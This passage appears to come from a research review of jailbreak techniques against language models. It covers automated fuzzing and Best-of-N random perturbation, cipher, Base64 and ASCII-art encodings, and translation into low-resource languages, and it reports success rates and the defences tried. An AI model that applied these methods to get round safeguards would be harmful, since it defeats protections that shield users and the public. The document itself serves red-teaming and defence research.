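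Programs with more steps generally did better, which supports Wei and colleagues' finding that combined attacks can succeed where simple ones fail. The search also produced Morse code, Pig Latin and ROT13, none of which was in the starting examples. But it depended heavily on human ideas. When Doumbouya and colleagues replaced the ready-made steps with two general ones that could in principle express any attack, the 20 best programs averaged less than 70% even after 80 rounds.

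Attacks transferred unevenly between models. The best attacks on Llama 3 70B didn't work on the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the best attacks on any of the six models worked well on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. A high transfer rate may therefore depend more on how easy the second model is to jailbreak than on the attack.

### Best-of-N: random changes without a search

GPTFuzzer and h4rm3l both learn from what has worked. The method in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) uses the target's answers only to decide when to stop. It scrambles some of the letters in the plain request, capitalises others at random, replaces a few characters and sends the result. If the model refuses, the method starts again from the original request with new random changes.

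They tried it on 159 requests, with up to 10,000 versions of each, and checked by hand every answer the automatic judge flagged. At least one version worked for 89% of the requests on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once in plain English worked for 0.6% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none on Gemini. With 100 versions of each request, the success rate was 50% on GPT-4o, at a cost of $9, and 41% on Claude.

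Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate rose with the number of tries N roughly according to a power law:

−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b).

When most requests have been answered, the left-hand side is close to the share still unanswered, and the constant b sets how quickly that share shrinks. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000, give b ≈ 0.28 and a ≈ 3.2. With these values, the formula gives a success rate of about 62% after 1,000 tries and 88% after 100,000. The predicted rate keeps rising with more tries, though each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

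A formula like this lets a developer run a small test and estimate what an attacker who makes many more tries could do. Using the first 1,000 tries, Hughes and colleagues predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to jailbreak.

Schaeffer and colleagues had attributed the slow rise to the few requests that are very hard to get answered. They also noted that the Best-of-N tries were not strictly independent, because the researchers had sent them in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success.

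Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that there is a fixed power law. In tests on small open-weight models, with up to 10,000 variations of each of 400 requests, the exponent kept rising, from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 tries. A power law fitted to the first 100 tries therefore overestimated how many requests would remain unanswered after 10,000. It was typically off by a factor of between 1.4 and 20, depending on the judge, compared with at most 1.2 for Biroli's own model, which lets the exponent change. Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to a faster, exponential approach to 100%. Biroli attributes this to small test sets, because once only the hardest request is left, the curve follows that request alone.

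Biroli's results call for caution because most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which a user of a hosted service can't do, although a check with scrambled characters gave a similar pattern. Human reviewers also found that only 14% of the answers the main judge had flagged on one model were harmful. Still, the results held up with a stricter judge, and a rising exponent would explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low. A developer that extrapolates a fixed power law from a short test may well underestimate a determined attacker's chance of success.

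### A better prompt or more tries

If a prompt works with probability p on each independent try, an attacker needs 1/p tries on average. Raising p from 0.1% to 5% cuts that average from 1,000 to 20. More tries can therefore substitute for a better template, unless p is zero, in which case only a different prompt will help.

Most of Best-of-N's success came from altering the text of requests. Repetition alone could also work, since a model's answers vary even when the prompt doesn't, so Hughes and colleagues tested it by sending the unaltered request 500 times. On GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 randomly altered versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests. When they ran the full attack with the models set to give their most likely answer each time, the success rate fell by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop.

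But the prompts this method finds are unreliable. When the researchers sent the successful prompts again, they got a harmful answer 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% on GPT-4o and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those rates are still far above the rate for a plain request, so the altered text had raised the odds, but success also depended on chance. The researchers found no pattern in which changes worked, though the same requests tended to be hard on most models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

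These results suggest that refusal depends partly on details of the text that don't affect its meaning. This fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation, since refusal training probably includes few harmful requests with scrambled letters. It also makes Best-of-N hard to patch, because there is no template to recognise and blocking one successful prompt leaves a practically unlimited supply of others. A developer could try to correct the spelling before the request reaches the model, or make the model less sensitive to spelling.

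Combining a template with random changes takes far fewer tries than random changes alone. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the start of a prompt with made-up examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues' version worked on 6.3% of requests by itself with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the prompt, needed 6,000 tries per request to reach a 74% success rate, but 274 with the many-shot text in front.

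Biroli's model separates the two sources of luck by allowing several answers to each altered prompt. At first, another answer to the same prompt helps an attacker as much as a new prompt does. According to the fitted parameters, further answers start to help less after about two on Llama 3.1 8B and 15 on Gemma 2 9B, so an attacker who keeps resending one prompt will eventually do worse than one who keeps changing it.

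It also depends on the defence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested open-weight models with a defence called SAGE, which has the model check a request for harm before answering it. They compared Best-of-N's random character changes with a fixed encoding that presents the request as code to complete. On Llama 3.1 8B, 100 tries with random characters got answers to 3% of requests. A single try with the encoding worked 4.7% of the time, and 100 tries got answers to 67% of requests, although only 24% of requests got an answer with specific, usable details. The self-check is a model output that varies from one try to the next, so resending the same prompt gives it another chance to fail.

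The random variation mattered more when a separate classifier screened the requests. A fixed prompt tends to get the same result from a classifier every time, so an attacker has to change the text to find a version that gets through. Zhang and colleagues also show that the rate per attempt can mislead defenders. On Gemma 2 9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and a classifier stopped 95.6%, but after 100 attempts per request, the attacker had succeeded on 12 out of 100 requests against SAGE and 10 out of 100 against the classifier.

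### Fuzzing in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, GPTFuzzer was doing much worse on newer models. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) compares fuzzers with a limit of 4,000 queries for 200 requests, or 20 per request. GPTFuzzer succeeded on 100% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 58% with GPT-4 Turbo and 28% with GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was still vulnerable to fuzzing. TurboFuzzLLM, an improved fuzzer of the same general type, succeeded on 98% of the requests with GPT-4o under the same limit.

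Old seeds were probably part of the problem. In *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025), GPTFuzzer did better on Llama 2 7B when it started from 48 templates from its own earlier successes than when it started from the original 77. Blind rewording also wastes queries. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a fuzzer that estimates which words contribute most to a refusal and mainly changes those, adjusting the surrounding text only slightly so that the prompt still reads naturally. In the same study, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 35% of requests within 25 queries, while PAIR, in which a language model reads each refusal and revises the prompt, succeeded on 62%.

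Other recent fuzzers change something besides the wording. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) represents an attack as a row of ones and zeros that records which strategies from a library it uses. The fuzzer searches for a good combination, and a language model turns it into a conversation. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) applies fuzzing to the chat format, the hidden text that marks where the system message and each speaker's turn begin. This requires control over the formatting, which anyone running an open-weight model has but users of a hosted chatbot normally don't.

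Security companies now use the technique too. *Open, Closed and Broken*, from Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, describes a program that evolves rewordings of a forbidden request while keeping its meaning. The share that got past the safeguards ranged from a few percent to high levels, depending on the model and the request's keyword.

Automated attacks still succeed against recent frontier models, but much less often than the figures from 2023 and 2024 suggest. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of attempts on 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The most successful method was tree-of-attacks, in which a language model writes several revisions at a time and drops the weaker ones. It succeeded on 8.8% of requests with Claude Fable 5.1, 8.5% with Claude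 Opus 4.8 and 5.0% with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.1 may not be weaker than Fable 5, because the researchers used a different attacking model against it and completed only part of one campaign against Fable 5.

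## Ciphers, encodings and ASCII art, from 2023

Best-of-N scrambles a request at random but leaves it mostly readable. An encoding changes the text by a fixed rule, so the result can look like nonsense, but anyone who knows the rule can recover the original exactly. Base64 was one of the first encodings to work as a jailbreak. Researchers then tried ciphers, Morse code and words drawn as ASCII art.

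### How an encoded request gets past a model

Imagine a chatbot whose developer has trained it to refuse questions about cake. A user can ask the same question in several forms:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain English | How do I bake a cake? |
| ROT13 (each letter moves 13 places) | Ubj qb V onxr n pnxr? |
| Caesar cipher (here, each letter moves three places) | Krz gr L ednh d fdnh? |
| Base64 | SG93IGRvIEkgYmFrZSBhIGNha2U/ |

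Base64 takes three characters at a time, which a computer stores as 24 ones and zeros. It cuts these into four groups of six and writes each group as one of 64 symbols, so "How" becomes "SG93".

The simplest defence is a filter that searches for the word "cake", but none of the encoded versions contain it. The developer could add the encoded word to the filter's list, but in Base64 its spelling depends on its position in the sentence. By itself, "cake" becomes "Y2FrZQ==", while in the question above it is part of "IGNha2U/".

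Refusal training may not help either, since it probably included few encoded requests. But the model can decode the question, because Base64 is common in emails and web pages and people use ROT13 to hide spoilers on forums. It can do this as it answers, or write out the decoded question first. Writing it out should make a refusal more likely, because the plain question is then part of the text the model is continuing. Wei and colleagues found some evidence of this with GPT-4. Encoding only the question worked on 9% of requests, asking only for an encoded answer worked on 6%, and doing both worked on 34%.

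Models seem to decode text partly by guessing what an English sentence is likely to say. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash harmless sentences in ten encodings. They decoded 45% of the sentences in well-known encodings, 25% in less common ones and 16% in ones the researchers had made up. The models did markedly worse when the researchers replaced the letters with random ones, which would make no difference to a computer program.

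### CipherChat and the cipher that wasn't there

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, held whole conversations in cipher. Their method, CipherChat, starts with a system prompt that tells the model it is an expert on a cipher, explains how the cipher works, and gives three enciphered examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. The prompt also tells the model not to act as a translator, because models tended to translate the message instead of answering it. The user then sends an enciphered question, and a simple program deciphers the answer.

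The team tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in English and Chinese, with 199 requests in each of 11 subject areas. GPT-4 gave natural, relevant answers to 94% of a sample of English questions in a Caesar cipher, 86% in Morse code and 100% in ASCII codes, which replace each letter with its number in a standard computer table. GPT-3.5 could do this only in ASCII codes, and only about half the time. On the 199 English questions about crime, 68.3% of GPT-4's answers in ASCII codes were harmful, compared with 37.2% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4, the more capable model, was easier to jailbreak because it could follow the encoded conversation.

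The researchers also tried SelfCipher, which has no cipher. The system prompt tells the model that it is an expert on "Cipher Code" and must communicate in it, but the examples, question and answer are all in plain English. This worked about as well as the real ciphers. The table shows how often GPT-4's answers to the crime questions were harmful. Every prompt included the three harmful examples.

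| Form of the text | Without the cipher instructions | With the cipher instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 1.0% | 70.9% (SelfCipher) |
| Caesar cipher | 52.8% | 73.4% |
| Morse code | 60.8% | 55.3% |
| ASCII codes | 57.8% | 68.3% |

Either the encoding or the instructions alone could raise the rate from 1% to more than half, and using them together added little or nothing. The first column is good evidence for mismatched generalisation, since only the form of the text differs between its rows. But SelfCipher's success needs another explanation, because refusal training covers plain English.

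Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model has a "secret cipher", which the prompt brings out. When they replaced "Cipher Code" with "English" in the instructions, the rate fell from 70.9% to 1.0%. The wording therefore matters, but several other terms worked too, and the result doesn't show that a hidden cipher exists. SelfCipher looks more like a role-play script combined with a short version of many-shot jailbreaking. It sets up a pretend situation with its own rules and gives three examples of the assistant complying. Without the harmful examples, it worked on only 3% of questions.

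Some of the real ciphers also depended on those examples. With harmless examples instead, the rate was still 39.7% for Morse code and 25.6% for the Caesar cipher, but only 2.0% for ASCII codes. A high success rate for an encoded prompt may therefore be due in large part to the plain tricks used with the encoding.

### ArtPrompt: drawing the forbidden word

In February 2024, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ArtPrompt*, hid a single word by drawing it. In ASCII art, "cake" might look like this:

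```
 ####   ###   #   #  #####
#      #   #  #  #   #
#      #####  ###    ###
#      #   #  #  #   #
 ####  #   #  #   #  #####
```

A person can read a word drawn in ASCII art at a glance, but a language model receives it as a sequence of spaces and symbols and has to infer which ones would be above one another on a page.

The researchers first measured how well models could do this with a benchmark, the Vision-in-Text Challenge. One part has 8,424 drawings of single letters and digits, covering 36 characters in 234 fonts. The other has 8,000 drawings of sequences of two to four characters in ten fonts. The main score is the share of drawings that the model reads without error. A second score gives partial credit, so reading "a7c" as "a1c" earns two thirds.

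GPT-4 did best, but it recognised only about a quarter of the single characters and 3% of the sequences. The prompt told the model whether to expect a letter or a digit, so random guessing would have scored about 5.6% on single characters, and Llama 2 7B did worse than that. Giving the models worked examples or asking them to reason step by step barely helped. GPT-3.5 got about half of the characters in a sequence right, which is hard to reconcile with its 13.5% on single characters.

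The attacker first masks, or removes, a word likely to trigger a refusal. A request with N words gives at most N masked versions, and fewer in practice because hiding "a" or "the" is pointless. A program then draws the missing word in ASCII art and adds the drawing to the request. The prompt explains how to read the letters one by one and tells the model to remember the word without saying it, then answer the question with the word filled in. For the chatbot that refuses to discuss cake, the question would be "How do I bake a [MASK]?", along with the drawing above.

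Jiang and colleagues tested this on five models with 50 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table combines these results with the benchmark scores. "Best font" means the single font that worked best, and "any font" means the attacker could use several.

| Model | Single characters read | Sequences read | Success, best font | Success, any font | Not refused, any font |
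|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.5% | 0.1% | 72% | 78% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 25.2% | 3.3% | 16% | 32% | 98% |
| Claude 2 | 11.2% | 0.3% | 20% | 52% | 60% |
| Gemini Pro | 13.0% | 0.3% | 60% | 76% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 0.4% | 14% | 20% | 68% |

The average success rate was 52% when a success with any of the fonts counted, compared with 28% for PAIR and 26% for GCG. The best single font averaged 36%, so part of the lead over PAIR and GCG may come from the extra tries that several fonts allow. The plain requests succeeded 6% of the time on Gemini and never on the other models.

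The team then tried three defences. A perplexity filter blocks text that a small language model predicts poorly, which is useful against the gibberish that GCG produces. In paraphrasing, GPT-3.5 rewords the prompt before the target model receives it. Retokenisation splits some words into smaller pieces than usual, which can disrupt attacks that depend on an exact sequence of tokens. The table gives the success rates with any font.

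| Defence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 32% | 52% | 76% | 20% | 52% |
| Perplexity filter | 78% | 28% | 50% | 76% | 18% | 50% |
| Paraphrase | 70% | 36% | 8% | 52% | 30% | 39% |
| Retokenisation | 54% | 56% | 30% | 86% | 32% | 52% |

The perplexity filter had almost no effect, probably because rows of repeated symbols are easy to predict. The researchers had also set its threshold high enough to let through every plain request in the test. Paraphrasing worked very well for Claude 2 but not for GPT-4 or Llama 2. Retokenisation made three of the five models easier to jailbreak. Jiang and colleagues guess that this is because the added spaces amount to a new font. With 50 requests, differences of a few percentage points mean little, but GPT-4's rise from 32% to 56% is a difference of 12 requests.

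### Why would an unreadable picture work?

GPT-4 can read only 3% of short sequences in ASCII art, so it is strange that hiding a word in a drawing gets it to answer a question about that word. Handa and colleagues found something similar when they tested ArtPrompt on newer models. GPT-4o never fully decoded the request, yet the judge marked 16% of its answers as harmful. Gemini 1.5 Flash decoded 2% of requests, but the attack succeeded 26% of the time.

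One likely reason is that the benchmark is harder than the attack. Many of its 234 fonts are barely legible, while the attack mostly used fonts that the models read relatively well. The attack prompt also includes instructions for separating the letters, and a real word is easier to guess than a random string such as "a7c". In one example that Jiang and colleagues published, GPT-4 correctly spelled out an 11-letter word. The attack also generally worked better when the drawings were readable. Its average success rate fell from 52% to 38% with fonts that the models read poorly, and to 31% with the letters arranged vertically.

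The attack usually hides one word, and a model that recognises two or three of its letters may also guess the word from the rest of the sentence. Handa and colleagues saw models do this with other encodings, reconstructing part of a sentence and inferring what it meant. A model can therefore fail a test of exact decoding and still understand the request.

Jiang and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that the model concentrates so much on the puzzle that it neglects safety. If so, the drawing would help the attack even when the model can't read it. Replacing the drawing with a meaningless one would test this. If the success rate stayed the same, the attack would not depend on the hidden word.

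Some of the apparent successes may not be real. GPT-4 refused only 2% of the ArtPrompt requests, but 66% of its answers were not harmful enough to count, and it may have misread the question in some of these cases. Handa and colleagues added a sentence to nudge the model towards complying. On Llama 3.1 8B, this sentence alone worked on 66% of the plain requests, while ArtPrompt worked on 38%, so the drawing probably made the attack worse. On GPT-4o the nudge alone never worked, so it can't by itself explain the 16% success rate there.

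Jiang and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on part of their benchmark, which raised its score on single characters from 10% to 72%. ArtPrompt's success rate with the best font fell from 72% to 64%. That difference is only four requests, so it is weak evidence that models that read the drawings better also refuse better. A later variant, *ArtPerception* (2025), adds a recognition pre-test to the attack.

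### The window of vulnerability

These results suggest that an encoding works best on models of middling ability. A weak model can't read the request. A strong one can, but it may also recognise that the request is harmful. Let d be the chance that the model decodes the request, and r the chance that it refuses once it has done so. The chance of success is then

d × (1 − r).

In an invented example, a weak model has d = 5% and r = 20%, for a success rate of 4%. A better model with d = 80% and r = 40% has a rate of 48%. For the best model, with d = 100% and r = 95%, the rate falls to 5%. The formula is only approximate, because it treats decoding as all or nothing.

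Handa and colleagues measured decoding and success for the same 50 harmful requests, so their results allow a rough check.

| Encoding | GPT-4o decoded | GPT-4o success | Gemini 1.5 Flash decoded | Gemini 1.5 Flash success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 100% | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| ROT13 | 98% | 24% | 0% | 2% |
| Leetspeak (numbers and symbols for letters) | 92% | 24% | 92% | 48% |
| Each word spelled backwards | 94% | 40% | 8% | 66% |
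| Other words substituted, with a key | 98% | 40% | 92% | 66% |
| Letters shifted one key along the keyboard | 6% | 16% | 0% | 2% |

An encoded request works as a jailbreak only if the model can read it and doesn't refuse it. In the ROT13 row, Gemini 1.5 Flash couldn't read the cipher, so it gave almost no harmful answers. GPT-4o could read it, as Wei and colleagues had guessed a successor to GPT-4 might. In the Base64 row, GPT-4o read every request but refused most of them. Similarly, in 2023 Claude 2 gave valid replies to 96% of CipherChat's questions in ASCII codes, and none of those replies were harmful.

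But decoding ability can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o read Base64, ROT13, backwards words and substituted words almost equally well, yet the success rates of jailbreaks using them ranged from 10% to 40%. The well-known encodings had the lowest rates. Handa and colleagues think developers had included these in safety training, and the pattern supports this. If GPT-4o had become good at recognising harm in anything it could read, the four rates should have been closer together.

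Researchers can also vary a cipher's difficulty while keeping the model the same. Huang, Li and Tang (2024) did this in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* by making up a new alphabet for each attempt and teaching it to the model with ten translation examples. They could set the difficulty by changing only a few letters or all 26. Yuan and colleagues had found that the 2023 models couldn't learn random alphabets even from more than ten examples, but by 2024 the best models could learn them.

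On Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the success rate rose and then fell as the researchers changed more letters. The models refused when the text was close to ordinary English and produced nonsense when it was too far from it. On the Gemini models, the success rate kept rising as the alphabets got easier. Stronger models were generally most vulnerable to harder alphabets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of 320 requests within 20 tries each, while eleven older encodings, including Base64, ROT13 and ASCII art, together worked on 21%.

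Huang and colleagues think translating leaves the model with less capacity to recognise harm, which is similar to Jiang and colleagues' idea about puzzles. They found that the models also did worse on general knowledge questions as the alphabets became harder. Mismatched generalisation could explain much the same pattern, because the more heavily a request is encoded, the less it resembles the refusal training. For this explanation to work, mismatched generalisation has to cover abilities the model picks up within the conversation as well as those from pretraining.

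*Three Minds, One Legend* (Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found the same peak in a model that can reason before it answers. It applied up to six ciphers to a request, one on top of another, and sent the result to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model recovered fewer requests with each added cipher, but the jailbreak success rate rose at first and then fell. The rate peaked at two ciphers without reasoning and at three with it, when the peak was higher, at over 65%. Reasoning seemed to protect the model against a single cipher but made it more vulnerable to several stacked together.

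The same study found that old encodings had almost stopped working on some models but not on others:

| Attack | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 0% | 0% | 52.8% |
| ROT13 | 3.2% | 0% | 45.6% |
| Caesar cipher | 7.2% | 0.8% | 54.4% |
| Stacked ciphers, chosen adaptively | 80.8% | 85.6% | 100% |

In Wei and colleagues' tests, Base64 had worked on more than a third of requests with both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Those tests used different requests and judges, but by 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had evidently dealt with plain Base64. DeepSeek-R1 is also a strong reasoning model, so ability alone doesn't protect a model from encoded requests. It was weak against nearly every attack in the study, which suggests the problem lies in its refusal training. The stacked attack tests more than encoding, because it also wraps the ciphers in a fictional story, gives the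 model decoding instructions and keeps trying new combinations.

The evidence from 2026 is clearer about how capable a model must be to use a cipher than about how capable it must be to resist one. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not, so greater ability is still making new encodings usable. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can learn an arbitrary cipher without extra training, and that their refusals weaken or disappear when they use it. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that encrypted instructions on a web page also affected Grok and Gemini, but this was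 prompt injection rather than a jailbreak.

When a developer adds a separate safeguard classifier, an encoding has to be readable to the model but unrecognisable to the classifier. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, against the classifier that Anthropic had deployed to block harmful biology. Most of the jailbreaks got almost nothing past it. Complex ciphers got through on 52% to 92% of attempts, but models using these ciphers lost about a third of their accuracy on test questions.

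## Prompts in other languages, from 2023

A request in Zulu can get past refusal training through mismatched generalisation, much as a request in Base64 can. The attacker doesn't need to know Zulu, because a translation service can put the request into Zulu and the answer back into English. Some people who speak Zulu may also get harmful answers without trying to jailbreak the model.

### Two studies from October 2023

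In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, into 12 languages. They sent the requests to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 without any role play or other trick, translated the answers back into English and labelled them by hand. They counted on-topic answers as successes, and nonsense or mere translations of the request as unclear. The table shows English and nine of the 12 languages.

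| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Mandarin | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |

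GPT-4 refused even fewer requests in Hmong than in Zulu, but it gave far fewer useful answers, because it often misread the request or just translated it. It sometimes took "write a script" to mean a script for the theatre.

Translating the requests into Zulu alone worked about as often as the AIM role-play template, which worked on 55.8% of the same requests. Base64 worked on 0.2%. A few months earlier, Wei and colleagues had measured 34% for Base64 on GPT-4, with different requests. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against Base64 in the meantime.

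The study's best-known figure is 79%, the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). This is higher than the rate for any single language because the attacker gets four tries. If success in each language were independent of success in the others, the four individual rates would combine to 84%. The actual figure is a little lower because the languages tended to work on some of the same requests, though the overlap was small. English got only one try per request, so its 1% is more fairly compared with Zulu's 53%.

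*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers both accidental and deliberate jailbreaks. Its test set, MultiJail, has 315 harmful requests in English, which native speakers translated into nine other languages. The researchers tested accidental jailbreaks by sending the translated requests unchanged. They tested deliberate ones by putting each translated request into the English AIM template, which an attacker might find online.

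| Language of the request | GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain | GPT-4, plain | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with AIM | GPT-4, with AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% | 72.1% | 28.3% |
| Average of the nine others | 10.2% | 6.0% | 80.9% | 40.7% |
| At least one of the nine | 44.8% | 27.3% | 99.4% | 79.1% |

Both studies report 79% for GPT-4 by coincidence. Yong and colleagues' figure is for plain requests in any of four languages, while Deng and colleagues' is for requests inside a template in any of nine.

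Deng and colleagues classed a language as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages used to train language models. Plain requests in the three low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, got harmful answers from GPT-4 10.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. Yong and colleagues got similar results where the two studies overlap. GPT-4's rate for Bengali was 12.7% in one study and 13.3% in the other, although the requests were different and only one study used human translators. MultiJail doesn't include Zulu or Scottish Gaelic, the languages in which Yong and colleagues got harmful answers much more often.

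With the AIM template, the gap between high- and low-resource languages mostly disappeared. But when the researchers translated the template as well as the request, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average rate of unsafe responses fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, with the largest drops in low-resource languages. They think the model no longer fully understood the template. An attacker may therefore do best to translate only the part that would trigger a refusal.

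### Why refusals weaken

A model may refuse less often in another language because its developer included little or no refusal training in that language, so the model has to apply what it learned in English, which may transfer poorly. The model may also know the language too poorly to recognise that a request is harmful, although its answer will then often be useless too. Finally, the translation may have changed the request into a milder one that the model has no reason to refuse.

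All of these raise the measured success rate, but they need different fixes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate them with item response theory, a method developed for exams. From a table of right and wrong answers, it estimates how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. Here the pupils are AI models and a right answer is a safe one, usually a refusal. The probability of a safe answer is

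σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The other symbols are:

- θ, how safe the model is in general, and δ, how much safer or less safe it is in this language
- β, how hard the request is to handle safely in English
- γ, how much harder the language makes every request
- τ, how much harder this particular request is in this particular language
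- α, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In an invented example, α is 1 and θ − β is 2.5. In English the other terms are zero, so the model answers safely 92% of the time. In a language with γ = 0.5, the rate is 88%. For a request that also has τ = 3 in that language, it falls to 27%. A small drop across all requests suggests an effect of the language as a whole, while a large drop on one request is more likely to come from its wording or subject.

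The data alone can't determine how to divide a drop between γ and τ. Zhang and colleagues therefore fixed the scale with 40 requests that behaved similarly in every language, and assumed that τ was close to zero unless the data clearly showed otherwise.

They fitted this to 1.9 million answers to the MultiJail requests, which GPT-5.2 judged. The answers came from 16 models, most tested at several levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. Many of the models were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast.

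Overall, the models were least safe in English. English had the highest failure rate of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from Grok and all four from DeepSeek. Across the Grok models, 22.0% of answers in English were unsafe, compared with 12.3% in Bengali. Only 2.2% of Grok's answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese showed signs of poor comprehension, so that probably doesn't explain the gap. The same pattern appeared with a second set of requests, and the researchers don't know what causes it. GPT models followed the older pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

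The request-specific effect, τ, outweighed the general effect of the language for 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, but for only 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Requests about theft and weapons had some of the highest values of τ, and requests about discrimination had lower ones.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but bad translations caused some of the most extreme cases. In the Bengali version of MultiJail, a question about how to "hot-wire a car" became one about how to warm a car, and "drugs" became "medicine". The models' answers to the car question counted as safe only 43% of the time. Some of the other answers may have been harmless replies to a harmless question, and so not jailbreaks. Native speakers who checked the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations found noticeable problems in 11% of them.

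Some requests had a high τ despite a perfect translation. Native speakers examined 30 of these and thought 12 involved an idea that was unfamiliar or sounded less threatening in their culture. For example, a US Social Security number means little in Bangladesh.

This makes mistranslation an unlikely general explanation, and the low rate of incomprehension is evidence against poor understanding, at least for these models and languages. But the method can't distinguish a lack of refusal training from weak transfer, because both would appear in the same terms. Researchers have to look inside a model to tell them apart.

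*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested whether three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, recognise harmful requests in other languages. It paired 385 harmful requests with harmless ones of similar wording, translated both, and trained simple detectors to distinguish them using the model's internal activity. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the detectors ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 85% of the time, even where the model often complied with the harmful requests. The model had the information it needed to refuse, but didn't use it. In Yoruba and Zulu, the detectors did little better than chance in the later layers, so the models had probably not recognised the harm.

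Weak transfer would explain the first group, and poor comprehension would explain the second. The evidence is indirect, because a detector can find information that the model never uses. In Llama and Aya, languages with a stronger internal signal of harm tended to have a weaker signal for refusal, while in Qwen the two signals rose together.

Two other studies also suggest that safety training transfers poorly across languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured how likely models were to produce standard refusal phrases, such as the Swahili "Samahani" ("sorry"), and found that the probability was close to zero in low-resource languages. This measure doesn't need a judge that can read Swahili, but it misses refusals in an unexpected language. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested models on spoken requests that switch between languages. Several models that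 were good at multilingual reasoning still complied often, so poor comprehension probably doesn't explain their compliance.

### Translation combined with other attacks

By 2025, plain translation had become a weak attack on the best commercial models. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, two Qwen2.5 models and two Llama 3.1 models in ten languages. They sent each request on its own and with each of two jailbreaks. One rewrites the request as a formula in formal logic. The other forbids the usual refusal phrases and adds a string of odd characters, which earlier researchers had tuned to work on GPT-4o. The table gives the share of 200 requests that got unsafe answers, for three of the models and six of the languages.

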